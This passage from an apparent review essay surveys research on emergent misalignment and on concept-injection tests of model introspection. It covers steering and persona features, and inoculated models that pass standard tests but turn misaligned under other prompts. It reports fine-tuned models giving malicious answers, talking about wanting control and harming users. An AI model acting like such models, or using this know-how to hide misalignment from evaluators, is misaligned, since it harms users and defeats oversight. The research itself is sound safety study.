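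*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment depends on seemingly minor properties of the training data. A few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model and protect it from further bad training. This effect turned out to be mostly an artefact of answer length, and once the lengths were matched, the model could become misaligned again. Nadaf replies that this result undermines the apparent protection but not the misalignment itself, which seems right.

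More seriously, the teaching control doesn't always work. When Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B on Betley's data, the insecure versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the versions trained on code for teaching. So there is good evidence that narrow training can make some models broadly malicious, but the evidence that perceived intent makes the difference comes from fewer models.

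### Personas the model already had

A language model learns during pretraining to continue text by all sorts of people and fictional characters. Later training makes it answer mostly as a helpful assistant. According to the persona account, the model can still write as the other characters, and some of them are more likely than the assistant to give bad advice without warning. Strengthening such a character lowers the loss on the new training examples. The character also has views on politics and crime, so the model's answers on those subjects change too. This would explain why GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned in the teaching control, since a helpful assistant would also write flawed code for a security course.

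Wang's group at OpenAI looked for these characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal state as a combination of a few features from a set of 2.1 million. They compared each feature's average activity before and after training on bad advice, selected the 1,000 that had risen most, and steered the model with each one. Ten had especially strong effects, and the strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. The researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, while subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features responded to sarcasm.

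Some evidence for the account doesn't depend on steering. OpenAI's o3-mini writes out its reasoning before it answers. After training that rewarded insecure code or bad advice, this reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" or "edgy" persona. The model received only scores for its answers during this training, so it had no malicious text to imitate. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment may draw on something the model already represents.

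Vetter's group repeated the steering in open models. For each one, they chose 25 to 39 features whose activity had changed with training and whose descriptions suggested a connection, then added them one at a time to a well-behaved version. The table gives the highest misalignment rates that kept incoherent answers to 10 per cent or less under steering, next to the highest rates from fine-tuning:

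| Model | Fine-tuning on bad advice | Steering with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.7% | 16.3% |

The 62 per cent came from a feature that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant. Only about a fifth of the chosen features worked, but random features from the same pool almost never did. In the three smaller models, the chosen features produced an average of 2 to 5 per cent misalignment at their most effective strength, and the random ones 0.2 per cent or less. The effect therefore isn't just the result of disturbing a model's internal state.

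Nadaf tried to identify the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's internal states reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf kept the few directions that captured most of this difference. The directions for medicine, finance, sport and code overlapped far more than random ones would.

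Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's internal states throughout fine-tuning. For a single direction u of length one, this means replacing a state h with

h − (h · u)u

so that nothing is left along u. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5. Adding the directions to the original model raised misalignment from zero to as much as 45.4 per cent.

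These are probably the strongest results for the persona account, because the directions came from a model that had never had the harmful training. However, the model being trained to give bad advice also stopped giving it. If it couldn't learn the narrow behaviour, there was nothing to generalise. Nadaf acknowledges that the experiment can't separate removing a source of misalignment from removing the ability to represent a bad character at all. It also involved only one model.

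### Characters that become harder to tell apart

Costa and Vicente think that harmful training may also damage the model's ability to represent different characters, an effect they call persona-model collapse. If training only moved the assistant towards a villain, the model should still play a nurse or an accountant as well as before. If training damaged the model's ability to represent characters in general, the model should play those roles worse.

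Each model took on 100 personas and answered 30 questions about morality ten times in each role, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o originally chose 0 or 5 for 19 per cent of its answers. This rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Answers also became less stable when the model repeated a question in the same role. A measure of stability fell by 75 per cent on average with insecure code and by 60 per cent with secure code, so most of that loss seems to come from fine-tuning in general.

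A loss of general ability probably doesn't explain the extreme answers. None of the four models did detectably worse on MMLU, and GPT-4o made no mistakes when asked to look up numbers in a table under the same rules for replying. In Qwen3-235B, the internal states for 1,000 different personas varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code than before it or after training on secure code. An earlier version of *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* reports that models trained on insecure code, with no assigned role, answered quite differently from the original models playing toxic characters.

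This is good evidence that something besides a change of character happens, but weaker evidence that the collapse causes malicious answers, because nobody in these experiments restored the lost distinctions to see whether the answers improved. A model that answered every moral question with 0 or 5 could still be kind. The same training might produce both the collapse and the malice without one causing the other, and Costa and Vicente claim only that the collapse is one aspect of emergent misalignment.

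### Explanations without a persona

Gouki Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the effect by the geometry of features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but only if some of their directions overlap. If the cosine of the angle between two directions is 0.3, moving a state 10 units along one also moves it 3 units along the other. Training that strengthens a feature for flawed advice could therefore also strengthen a nearby feature for toxic speech, even if the model represents no character with both traits. According to Vetter's group, the proposal implies that data whose features lie closer to toxic ones should produce more misalignment.

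The persona and spillover accounts overlap, since features for the traits of one character might well lie close together. They would make different predictions about training data that lie near toxic features but don't suggest a malicious author. Gupta's experiment with unusual tastes doesn't clearly provide such a case, because someone who professes a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos could be a sarcastic or contrarian character. The persona account can therefore explain this result too.

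Edward Wyse and colleagues (2025) explain the effect as a heightened sensitivity to prompts. They propose that the fine-tuned model interprets seemingly neutral questions as having hostile intent and responds accordingly. For example, it might treat a question about what it would do as ruler of the world as an invitation to play a tyrant. If they are right, misalignment should vary greatly with a prompt's wording, and prompts that stress honesty should reduce it.

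The wording of a prompt does matter, but sometimes in ways that count against this account. Inoculation prompting, a method of preventing emergent misalignment, puts an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every harmful training example and leaves it out when people use the model. The model then usually behaves well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained this way became misaligned again under prompts such as "You are a direct, honest assistant". That prompt expresses no obvious hostile intent, but it does resemble the one used in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought the behaviour back more strongly when they produced internal states closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt.

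In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment entirely by similarity to the training data. For 822 real chatbot requests that could have harmful answers, they measured the distance between the original model's internal state and its average state for the harmful training prompts. The closer a request was to that average, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean exactly reversed order. This figure somewhat overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 requests.

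Telling the original model to be evil produced no such relationship with distance, and Li's group concludes that fine-tuning doesn't activate an evil persona. That seems right if the persona is supposed to control every answer. But misaligned models still give harmless answers most of the time, and a persona that became active mainly in familiar contexts would also produce the relationship seen after fine-tuning.

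Another of Li's results is harder to explain with a single persona. In one model, the directions that separated misaligned from aligned answers were very similar after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it *more* misaligned. Nadaf found strong similarity between three misaligned models, but all three had learned from bad advice. Wang's group had noticed that models trained on code talked more about wanting control, while those trained on advice were more likely to harm the user.

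Emergent misalignment may therefore be another case of multiple realisation, in which different internal changes produce answers that a judge puts in the same category. Similar directions across models wouldn't rule this out because, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out, different components could still produce the behaviour in each model.

### From control to cause

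*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the term "control handle" for what steering identifies. Fine-tuning may have made the model malicious through a different mechanism. Similarly, caffeine keeps people awake, but a particular sleepless night may have had another cause. Stopping the behaviour doesn't identify its cause either, just as a sleeping pill may work whether coffee or a noisy street kept someone awake.

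Amplifying the feature produced 62 per cent misalignment in Gemma 3, much more than the 35 per cent from fine-tuning, because Vetter's group chose the strength that gave the most misalignment. Fine-tuning may raise the same feature by far less. A more informative pair of tests would raise the feature in the original model by exactly as much as fine-tuning did, and return it to its original value in the fine-tuned model. If misalignment fell from 30 to 20 per cent in the second test, the feature would account for about a third of it, given everything else that fine-tuning had changed.

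To find ways to repair misaligned models, OpenAI looked at features that had become less active after training on bad advice. Its December 2025 post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, describes one that is most active at the start of the assistant's reply. Raising its activity brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. But lowering many of the best features for repair did little to make the original model malicious. OpenAI distinguishes these "protective" features from the personas that drive misalignment. Vetter's group found a similar mismatch in Qwen and Gemma 2, where the features that best induced misalignment didn't reliably repair it. Features whose activity rose more during fine-tuning also didn't tend to have larger effects when the group steered with them.

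Ablating a feature without changing the behaviour can also mislead. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of persona features, reports that ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour it was tied to, probably because several features contributed to that behaviour.

A feature's name may also be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a feature automatically labelled "references to coffee" that mainly tracked the letters "coff". Wang's group had better grounds for the name "toxic persona", because the feature also responded to requests to adopt a persona, and steering with it produced answers in the style of a comic villain. But "persona" is still an interpretation, since a feature for villainous dialogue might behave in much the same way.

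The evidence that persona features cause emergent misalignment goes beyond steering. They become more active in fine-tuned models without steering, and lowering some of them reduces the misalignment. When Nadaf removed the persona directions from an already misaligned model, the rate of misalignment fell by 36 per cent. These features therefore probably contribute to misalignment in the models studied, but it is unclear how much of it they account for or how they lead to malicious sentences.

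### Three grades of evidence

Gupta and colleagues think that research on human-like misbehaviour often claims more than it has shown. They distinguish three kinds of evidence and ask researchers to state which kind they have:

- **Behavioural** evidence shows that a model does something at a certain rate, under stated conditions and according to a stated judge.
- **Functional** evidence shows that the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect, such as misleading the people who use the model. This is a different sense of "function" from Cummins's or Marr's.
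- **Causal-mechanistic** evidence shows why the behaviour happens, by intervening on a proposed cause and testing alternatives.

Most of the evidence about emergent misalignment is behavioural, such as the finding that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 6 per cent of these questions. Showing that the model will harm its users would require functional evidence, which for effects on people usually means studying people as well as having a language model grade answers. Saying that the model has become evil suggests a lasting motive, which these experiments do not establish.

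The third category combines two kinds of claim that are worth separating, because Gupta's group allows the cause to be anything from a training signal to an internal mechanism. Betley's comparison of secure with insecure code was already an intervention on the training data, so it gave causal evidence that the insecure examples made GPT-4o misaligned, but it didn't show what happened inside the model. Doctors were similarly confident that ether made patients unconscious without knowing how.

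Someone might object that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous, and that companies have used calls for more research to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues reply that behavioural evidence can be enough to justify monitoring or further tests, and that it may be right to act while the explanation is uncertain. Their demand is about how researchers describe a result. This seems fair, since a developer doesn't need to know whether GPT-4o contains a toxic persona to stop training customer-service models on bad advice.

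### Prediction and repair

Behavioural evidence justifies a warning that narrow fine-tuning may have broad effects, and it gives developers a reason to test a fine-tuned model on subjects outside its training data. It also supports predictions about similar cases. GPT-4o trained on another few thousand examples of insecure code, for example, will probably be misaligned too.

Emergent misalignment can be remedied without a theory of personas. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most of them learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of the skill by step 8 of 40, with no detectable misalignment. On average, stopping training before misalignment appeared preserved 93 per cent of what the models had learned. Wang's group reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's misalignment to 0.1 per cent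 by training it on about 120 examples of secure code.

Information from inside the model can improve predictions before anyone has a mechanism. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning could help predict its answers to particular questions afterwards, much as Li's group did with distance. In GPT-4o, monitoring the toxic persona feature would have given a developer an earlier warning than the usual tests. The feature rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data were bad, while the tests still found no misalignment. Malicious answers appeared at 25 per cent when the data were health advice and at 75 per cent when they were code.

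But these are still correlations, and they may fail when conditions change. Li's group rewrote training data as code instead of advice, keeping the content the same, and found that the format alone could cut misalignment by about half. Neither the shared misalignment direction nor simple distance could predict what would happen when they paraphrased the test questions, though a more detailed direction, fitted to one training set, did better. To know in advance which measure will work for a new model or kind of data, we would need to know what the measure tracks and whether the same process is still producing the answers.

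Knowing the mechanism matters even more for telling whether a repair has removed the problem or hidden it. Inoculated models pass the standard tests, and their remaining misalignment shows up only under a different prompt. Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, then measured how strongly they had to be added back to restore the behaviour. The strength required was no greater than for the original model, and about 97 per cent of the removed structure had formed again, which someone who knew only the misalignment rate would have had no reason to look for.

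Targeted repair also depends on details that behavioural tests can't reveal. Removing the persona directions during fine-tuning prevented misalignment in Nadaf's model. Lyndon Drake and Zandi Eberstadt tried a similar-sounding method, steering a smaller Qwen model away from a misaligned persona during training. According to Nadaf, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 per cent. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that subtracting the direction pushed the model past zero, and training compensated by pushing back.

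## Reports of injected concepts: a mechanism found, its function disputed

Adding a steering vector changes what a model talks about. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked whether a model can also tell that someone has added one. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested nine of the company's Claude models.

Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its internal state, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for "bread", he recorded the model's internal state just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state for other words. He added this vector at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered. Another Claude model graded the answers, counting one as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and claimed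 a detection before mentioning that concept.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 per cent of trials when Lindsey used the most effective layer and strength. None of the nine models claimed a detection in 100 trials without an injection. In one odd failure, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

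No false claims in 100 trials means the true rate of false claims is probably below 3 per cent, since a model with a 3 per cent rate would make none in that many trials only about one time in twenty. In this set-up, a claimed detection is therefore good evidence of an injection, but a denial is poor evidence that there wasn't one.

### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective awareness if it meets four conditions:

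- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** It depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** This influence doesn't pass through the model's own earlier output.
- **Metacognitive representation.** The model registers something about its state before or while reporting it, and doesn't just turn the state into words.

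A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so gives an accurate description, but not a grounded one. A model that notices it keeps mentioning bread and concludes that someone must be steering it fails on internality, because it drew that conclusion from its own output.

The last condition is the hardest to test. If someone asks a model what it is thinking about while steering it towards "love", it may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" because the steering has made that the most probable word. Lindsey's yes-or-no question makes this less likely, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". He acknowledges that this evidence is indirect and that he did not find the metacognitive representation itself.

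This definition is functional because it concerns what a report depends on. Lindsey doesn't claim that Claude has human-like self-awareness or subjective experience, and he thinks the mechanism could be shallow and narrowly specialised. He also warns that a model may make up the rest of its description, such as a remark that the thought felt like a gentle intrusion.

### Whether injection just makes a model say yes

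The vectors might simply push the model towards answering "yes". To test this, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no", and the number of "yes" answers did not rise. He also considered whether the model claimed a detection because doing so let it talk about the injected concept. In another version of the prompt, the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, but it still detected 18 per cent of injections.

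A general shift towards answering "yes" seems to explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, appears to detect injected concepts. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reports that injection also pushed this model towards "yes" on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and that this shift entirely accounted for its apparent detections. The paper allows that larger models may differ.

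Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried stranger controls on Qwen3-235B, a large open model. Injection gave it little general tendency to say "yes". But at one of the better settings, it claimed to feel as though it had hands 29 per cent of the time, and agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. With injections at many layers, it was as likely to report that another model had received a thought as that it had received one itself.

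Lederman and Mahowald concluded that the results at those layers reflected a bias towards "yes" that was specific to this kind of prompt. At other layers, the model reported an injection in itself more often than it answered "yes" to any of the control questions, and they ran most of their later tests there. In 30 trials without an injection, it never falsely reported one. They found the same general pattern in Llama 3.1 405B. So the phenomenon exists in these models, but an experimenter who used only the original question would overestimate it.

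### Traces of an earlier injection

Theia Vogel reproduced the basic effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, in late 2025. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues made the test harder by removing the vector before asking the model about it. A language model stores some of its calculations for earlier tokens so it doesn't have to repeat them. The researchers added the vector only while the model processed a fixed opening exchange, then asked whether someone had injected a concept. The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the answer had to come from traces in the stored calculations.

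With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability rose to 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one.

Other changes to the prompt also had large effects. When asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model distinguished injected from normal trials with 68 per cent accuracy without a document and 84 per cent after a passage of meaningless filler. In Llama 3.3 70B, the helpful document reduced accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

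Bogen and Woodward would treat such sensitivity to the procedure as a warning sign. The comparison between identical texts is still good evidence that the injection affected the answers, but it makes little sense to quote a single detection rate for a model. Some results also suggest that injection makes the model less certain in general. It shifted answers to simple factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points, but answers to questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points. In several conditions, the shift on these harder questions was larger than the shift on the question about injection.

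Pearson-Vogel and her colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an intermediate state, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped at an earlier layer. Near layer 60 of 64, the probability of "yes" after an injection was close to 100 per cent, but it fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late fall in their models. A model can therefore carry a strong signal of the injection and still answer "no", so tests of its answers alone would miss the signal.

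### Evidence carriers and gates

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, traced how injecting a concept leads Gemma 3 27B to report detecting one. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62, and the model detected about 39 per cent of the injections.

The first experiments tested how far the behaviour depended on the prompt. The model made no false claims with the original wording, with a version that offered a different topic, or with one that called for caution and said injections were rare. It did make false claims when the prompt did not mention injection, when it hinted that an injected thought would be on the tip of the model's tongue, and when it presented the exchange as a story about an AI.

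To find the components responsible for detection, the researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average value in runs without an injection. Doing this to the attention heads of any one layer made little difference. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP, which processes each position separately, had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39 to 24 per cent. This MLP was also the only component that significantly raised detection when they copied its values from a run with an injection into one without.

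They then used transcoders, networks trained to imitate these parts of a model with features that are easier to interpret. They picked out the 200 features that most strongly favoured "no" over "yes" and called them gates. Many gates are most active when nothing is injected, and become less active with a strong injection in either direction along a vector.

No single feature can respond in this way by itself, since a feature that falls as a number rises will normally rise as that number falls. Two earlier features can make it possible. In this toy version, x is the strength of the injection, which is negative if someone subtracts the vector:

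```
carrier 1 = max(0, x)
carrier 2 = max(0, −x)
gate      = max(0, 4 − carrier 1 − carrier 2)
```

The gate is at 4 without an injection. It falls to 1 whether x is 3 or −3, because the two carriers add up to the absolute value of x. (The neurons in the adding networks computed absolute values in the same way.) If the model answers "no" whenever the gate is above 2, it detects both injections.

The real network has hundreds of thousands of these "evidence carriers", each with only a weak effect. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the injected concept is "granite", and others respond to interjections and other informal phrases.

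When Macar and colleagues returned the gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model claimed an injection up to 25 per cent of the time. Changing the features that most favoured "yes" had no meaningful effect, so in this model an injection seems to produce a "yes" mainly by weakening the default "no".

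The evidence for the carriers is less complete. Removing them roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate, as expected under the account, but removing the top-ranked ones reduced detection only slightly. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the large number of carriers. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to test. The features also come from an approximation of the model and may not match its computation exactly.

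Even so, the circuit makes it unlikely that the simplest explanation is right, namely that detection depends only on how far a vector points towards "yes". If it did, subtracting concept B from concept A and subtracting A from B could not both trigger detection. Both did in 23 per cent of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts.

### What training contributes

Before fine-tuning, Gemma claimed to detect an injection 42 per cent of the time when there was none, and about as often when there was one. To find out which stage of training made the difference, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each stage. The scores below subtract the rate of false claims from the rate of detection, so a model that guesses at random scores about zero:

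| Training of OLMo | Detections minus false claims |
|---|---|
| Published copy after fine-tuning on good answers | −11.5 points |
| Published copy after preference training | +9.8 points |
| Researchers' own preference training | +14.4 points |
| The same, with the preferences shuffled | +0.6 points |
| Researchers' training on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 points |

Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. The benefit seems to come from this contrast, because training on the preferred answers alone did not produce it. The subject of the answers mattered little, since training on any one kind of data helped at least somewhat and leaving out any one kind did no great harm.

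Presumably nobody injected concepts during this training. If so, training didn't select the gates for detecting injections, although detecting them is now part of the gates' causal role. Perhaps training favoured reliably answering "no" when that was the correct answer, and an injection happens to disrupt that response.

The model also seems to detect more than it normally reports. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's internal state that is involved in refusing requests. With a weaker injection than before, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. They also trained a single vector and left it in place permanently, which improved detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false claims.

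They take this to mean that the vector brings out an ability the model already had, because the most effective layers for injection stayed much the same. But they trained the vector on examples of correct reports, so it could also have added something new. That worry is greater when researchers retrain the model more extensively, as Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa did to reach a detection rate of 95.5 per cent. Their result shows that a model can learn the task, but not what it could do before the retraining.

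### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate measured detecting an injection and naming the concept together. Macar and colleagues separated the two by starting the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about" and letting the model finish the sentence. The model detected injections best in the middle layers, but its naming improved as the injections moved towards the late layers. Returning the gates to normal removed about three-quarters of the detections but reduced correct naming only from 58 to 46 per cent. The two abilities therefore depend largely on different mechanisms.

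Lederman and Mahowald go further and argue that detection is content-agnostic: the model can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify it. They injected 821 concepts. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 54 per cent of injections but named the right concept only 14 per cent of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75 per cent were "apple", regardless of the injected concept. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21 per cent. A model with partial access to the concept should have made more guesses close to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

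They then tried to change detection and naming independently. In one experiment, they put the concept word into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, so the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. This improved naming more than detection at every layer. In another, they steered Qwen only until the end of the prompt. Detection hardly changed, but after injections in the later layers the model mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses also tended to appear about 12 words into an answer, earlier than right ones.

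They propose that the model first detects an anomaly and then has to describe it. It usually defaults to a common, concrete word, unless continued steering pushes it towards the right one. They compare this with a well-known account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study Nisbett and Wilson described, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then attributed their choice to the quality of the material.

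The results of Pearson-Vogel and her colleagues seem to point the other way. After removing the vector, they had their model choose the injected concept from a list of nine. It almost always chose correctly when the concept was "programming" and usually did for "death" and "truth", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection may leave a trace that makes the right word more probable without the model recognising it as the injected one.

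Detection depends partly on which concept is injected, since Gemma detected "trees" 97 per cent of the time and "monuments" never. But this doesn't show that the detecting part of the model identifies the concept. It could respond more often to some concepts than to others and still produce the same signal whichever one it detects.

If Lederman and Mahowald are right, then in many of Lindsey's successes the detection may meet his fourth condition, but the correct word doesn't, because it comes from the steering in much the same way as "love" did. His own results with random vectors also suggest a detector that doesn't identify what it detects. Opus 4.1 claimed a detection in 9 of 100 trials with strong random vectors, which don't stand for any known concept, and named things like "Pennsylvania".

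### Prompts that resemble an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that some models can detect injections but doubt that this amounts to introspection. They set two requirements for introspection. *Privileged access* requires the report to depend on something about the internal state that nobody could work out from the input alone. *Second-order computation* requires the model to represent something about its own states, such as that one of them is abnormal. Merely using those states isn't enough, because a model uses them for everything it does, including tasks nobody would call introspection, such as judging whether a film review is favourable.

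Several earlier studies fail the first requirement. In one, models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal states. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input predicted the labels as well, so the task didn't require introspection. Concept injection meets this requirement by design, because the input text is the same with and without an injection.

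To examine what the reports were tracking, Singh and colleagues added trials that they called "gaslight" trials. These began with a string of sentences saying that the model was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response, but nobody altered the model's internal state. The model then had to say whether it had received an injected thought. These are the rates at which three of their models said it had:

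| Model | Nothing done | Real injection | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

Gemma was more than four times as likely to report an injection after the misleading prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B also detected real injections and frequently reported injections after the misleading prompts. Gemma's low detection rate may be partly due to the procedure, since Singh and colleagues injected at layer 8 in this test and Macar's team got a rate of 39 per cent at layer 37. But a higher detection rate wouldn't account for the false reports.

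The question was arguably unfair, because the prompt had in a sense put a thought into the model's "mind" and the only alternative was to report that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version that offered "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With the main wording, Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance. With a more conversational wording, it answered "thought injection" on 40 per cent of the injected trials and 17 per cent of the prompt-only ones, so it seems to have had some ability to tell them apart. However, it answered "prompt manipulation" more often on the injected trials (38 per cent) than on the prompt-only ones (28 per cent).

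Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular, but they don't conclude that the models cannot introspect. They note that a model could pass their three-way test without meeting the second requirement, for instance by responding to a telltale sign of an injection.

### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) write in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that, on many orthodox philosophical accounts, people know their own mental states immediately and in a way nobody else can. They prefer a less demanding definition that drops immediacy and gives less weight to privileged access. Pearson-Vogel and her colleagues also use a less demanding definition, but they still require that outsiders couldn't make the same report without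 special access. They explicitly don't claim second-order monitoring.

Singh and colleagues criticise the strong claim that a model has a dedicated ability to inspect its own hidden states. They acknowledge that Lindsey doesn't make this claim and defines his target functionally, but they argue that functional success doesn't justify the stronger reading that a term like "introspective awareness" suggests. Their warning to readers is fair, but it doesn't count against Lindsey's definition.

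Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. It meets Lindsey's conditions if the report depends on an internal change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of that change into words. Lindsey had already allowed that a model might recognise only that a thought was unusual. Similarly, someone who says "I feel dizzy" is reporting their own state even if they can't tell whether a drug or a fairground ride caused it.

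This seems to answer the objection that models confuse injections with prompts. A model can report a state without identifying its source, as Singh and colleagues grant. But it doesn't answer the demand for second-order computation. The dizzy person has a thought about their own condition, while the model might only have a detector that triggers the word "yes". Singh and colleagues give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of an internal state passes a threshold. Its reports would be reliable even though it represents nothing about itself.

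Zou's group designed a task that is harder to pass with such a crude alarm. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, added a concept vector at one of them or at none, and asked which it was. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't draw on anything it had already written. Across six ways of labelling the positions, three models with 4 to 12 billion weights picked the right position 44 to 66 per cent of the time, where chance was 10 per cent. With random vectors of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so the models weren't just finding the largest disturbance.

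The researchers selected the 300 concepts that worked best, and with some sets of labels Llama 3.1 8B usually named a position even when nothing had been injected. But a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain how a model picks the right position out of ten.

The mechanism has two parts. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. The researchers replaced the first group's outputs with those it produces when a concept is injected at one position, and did the same for the router heads with a different position. The models reported the position used for the router heads 38 to 40 per cent of the time, and the position used for the first group only 3 to 5 per cent of the time.

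Macar's group had found that attention mattered little. The difference may come from the tasks, because reporting *where* an injection happened requires carrying information between positions, which only attention can do. Both accounts include a gate-like mechanism, but its parts differ, so this could be another case of multiple realisation.

None of this establishes second-order computation. A head can pick out the position with the most unusual values without representing those values as its own. Induction heads also find particular positions, and they aren't described as introspective. Zou and colleagues say they study introspection only in a functional sense and make no claim about awareness.

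The models may be responding to something odd in the conversation rather than to their own state. When Lederman and Mahowald made it look as if a model had said "Bread." for no reason, but injected nothing, neither of their models claimed an injection. Odd text therefore does not always produce a false report, although Singh's much more insistent prompts did. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) separates the two explanations more clearly with a task for vision-language models. The model sees a picture, names the main object in it and separately names any injected thought. A report counts as clean only if the model names the injected concept without also claiming to see it.

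### Why looking inside may not settle it

Singh and colleagues want evidence about internal organisation because two mechanisms can produce identical reports. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue, conversely, in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers who look for beliefs, desires or intentions inside a model need to observe much more of its behaviour in different circumstances.

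Friedman and Duede's example for belief uses a distinction from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A lawyer may *accept* that a client is innocent, and argue on that basis in court, without believing it. Acceptance and belief can both guide what someone says, and both can be consistent with other things the person believes or accepts. To tell them apart, we have to see what happens when the evidence or the practical stakes change. Friedman and Duede doubt that a probe, a classifier that outputs "true" or "false" based on a model's internal states, could detect such a fine distinction.

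A probe may also pick up something that often accompanies truth, such as being widely believed. One probe seemed to have found a model's representation of truth but failed on sentences containing "not". One proposal is that function vectors, which trigger a task in a model, might count as intentions. These vectors can represent something abstract, as intentions do, but an intention should also be fairly stable and resist being reconsidered.

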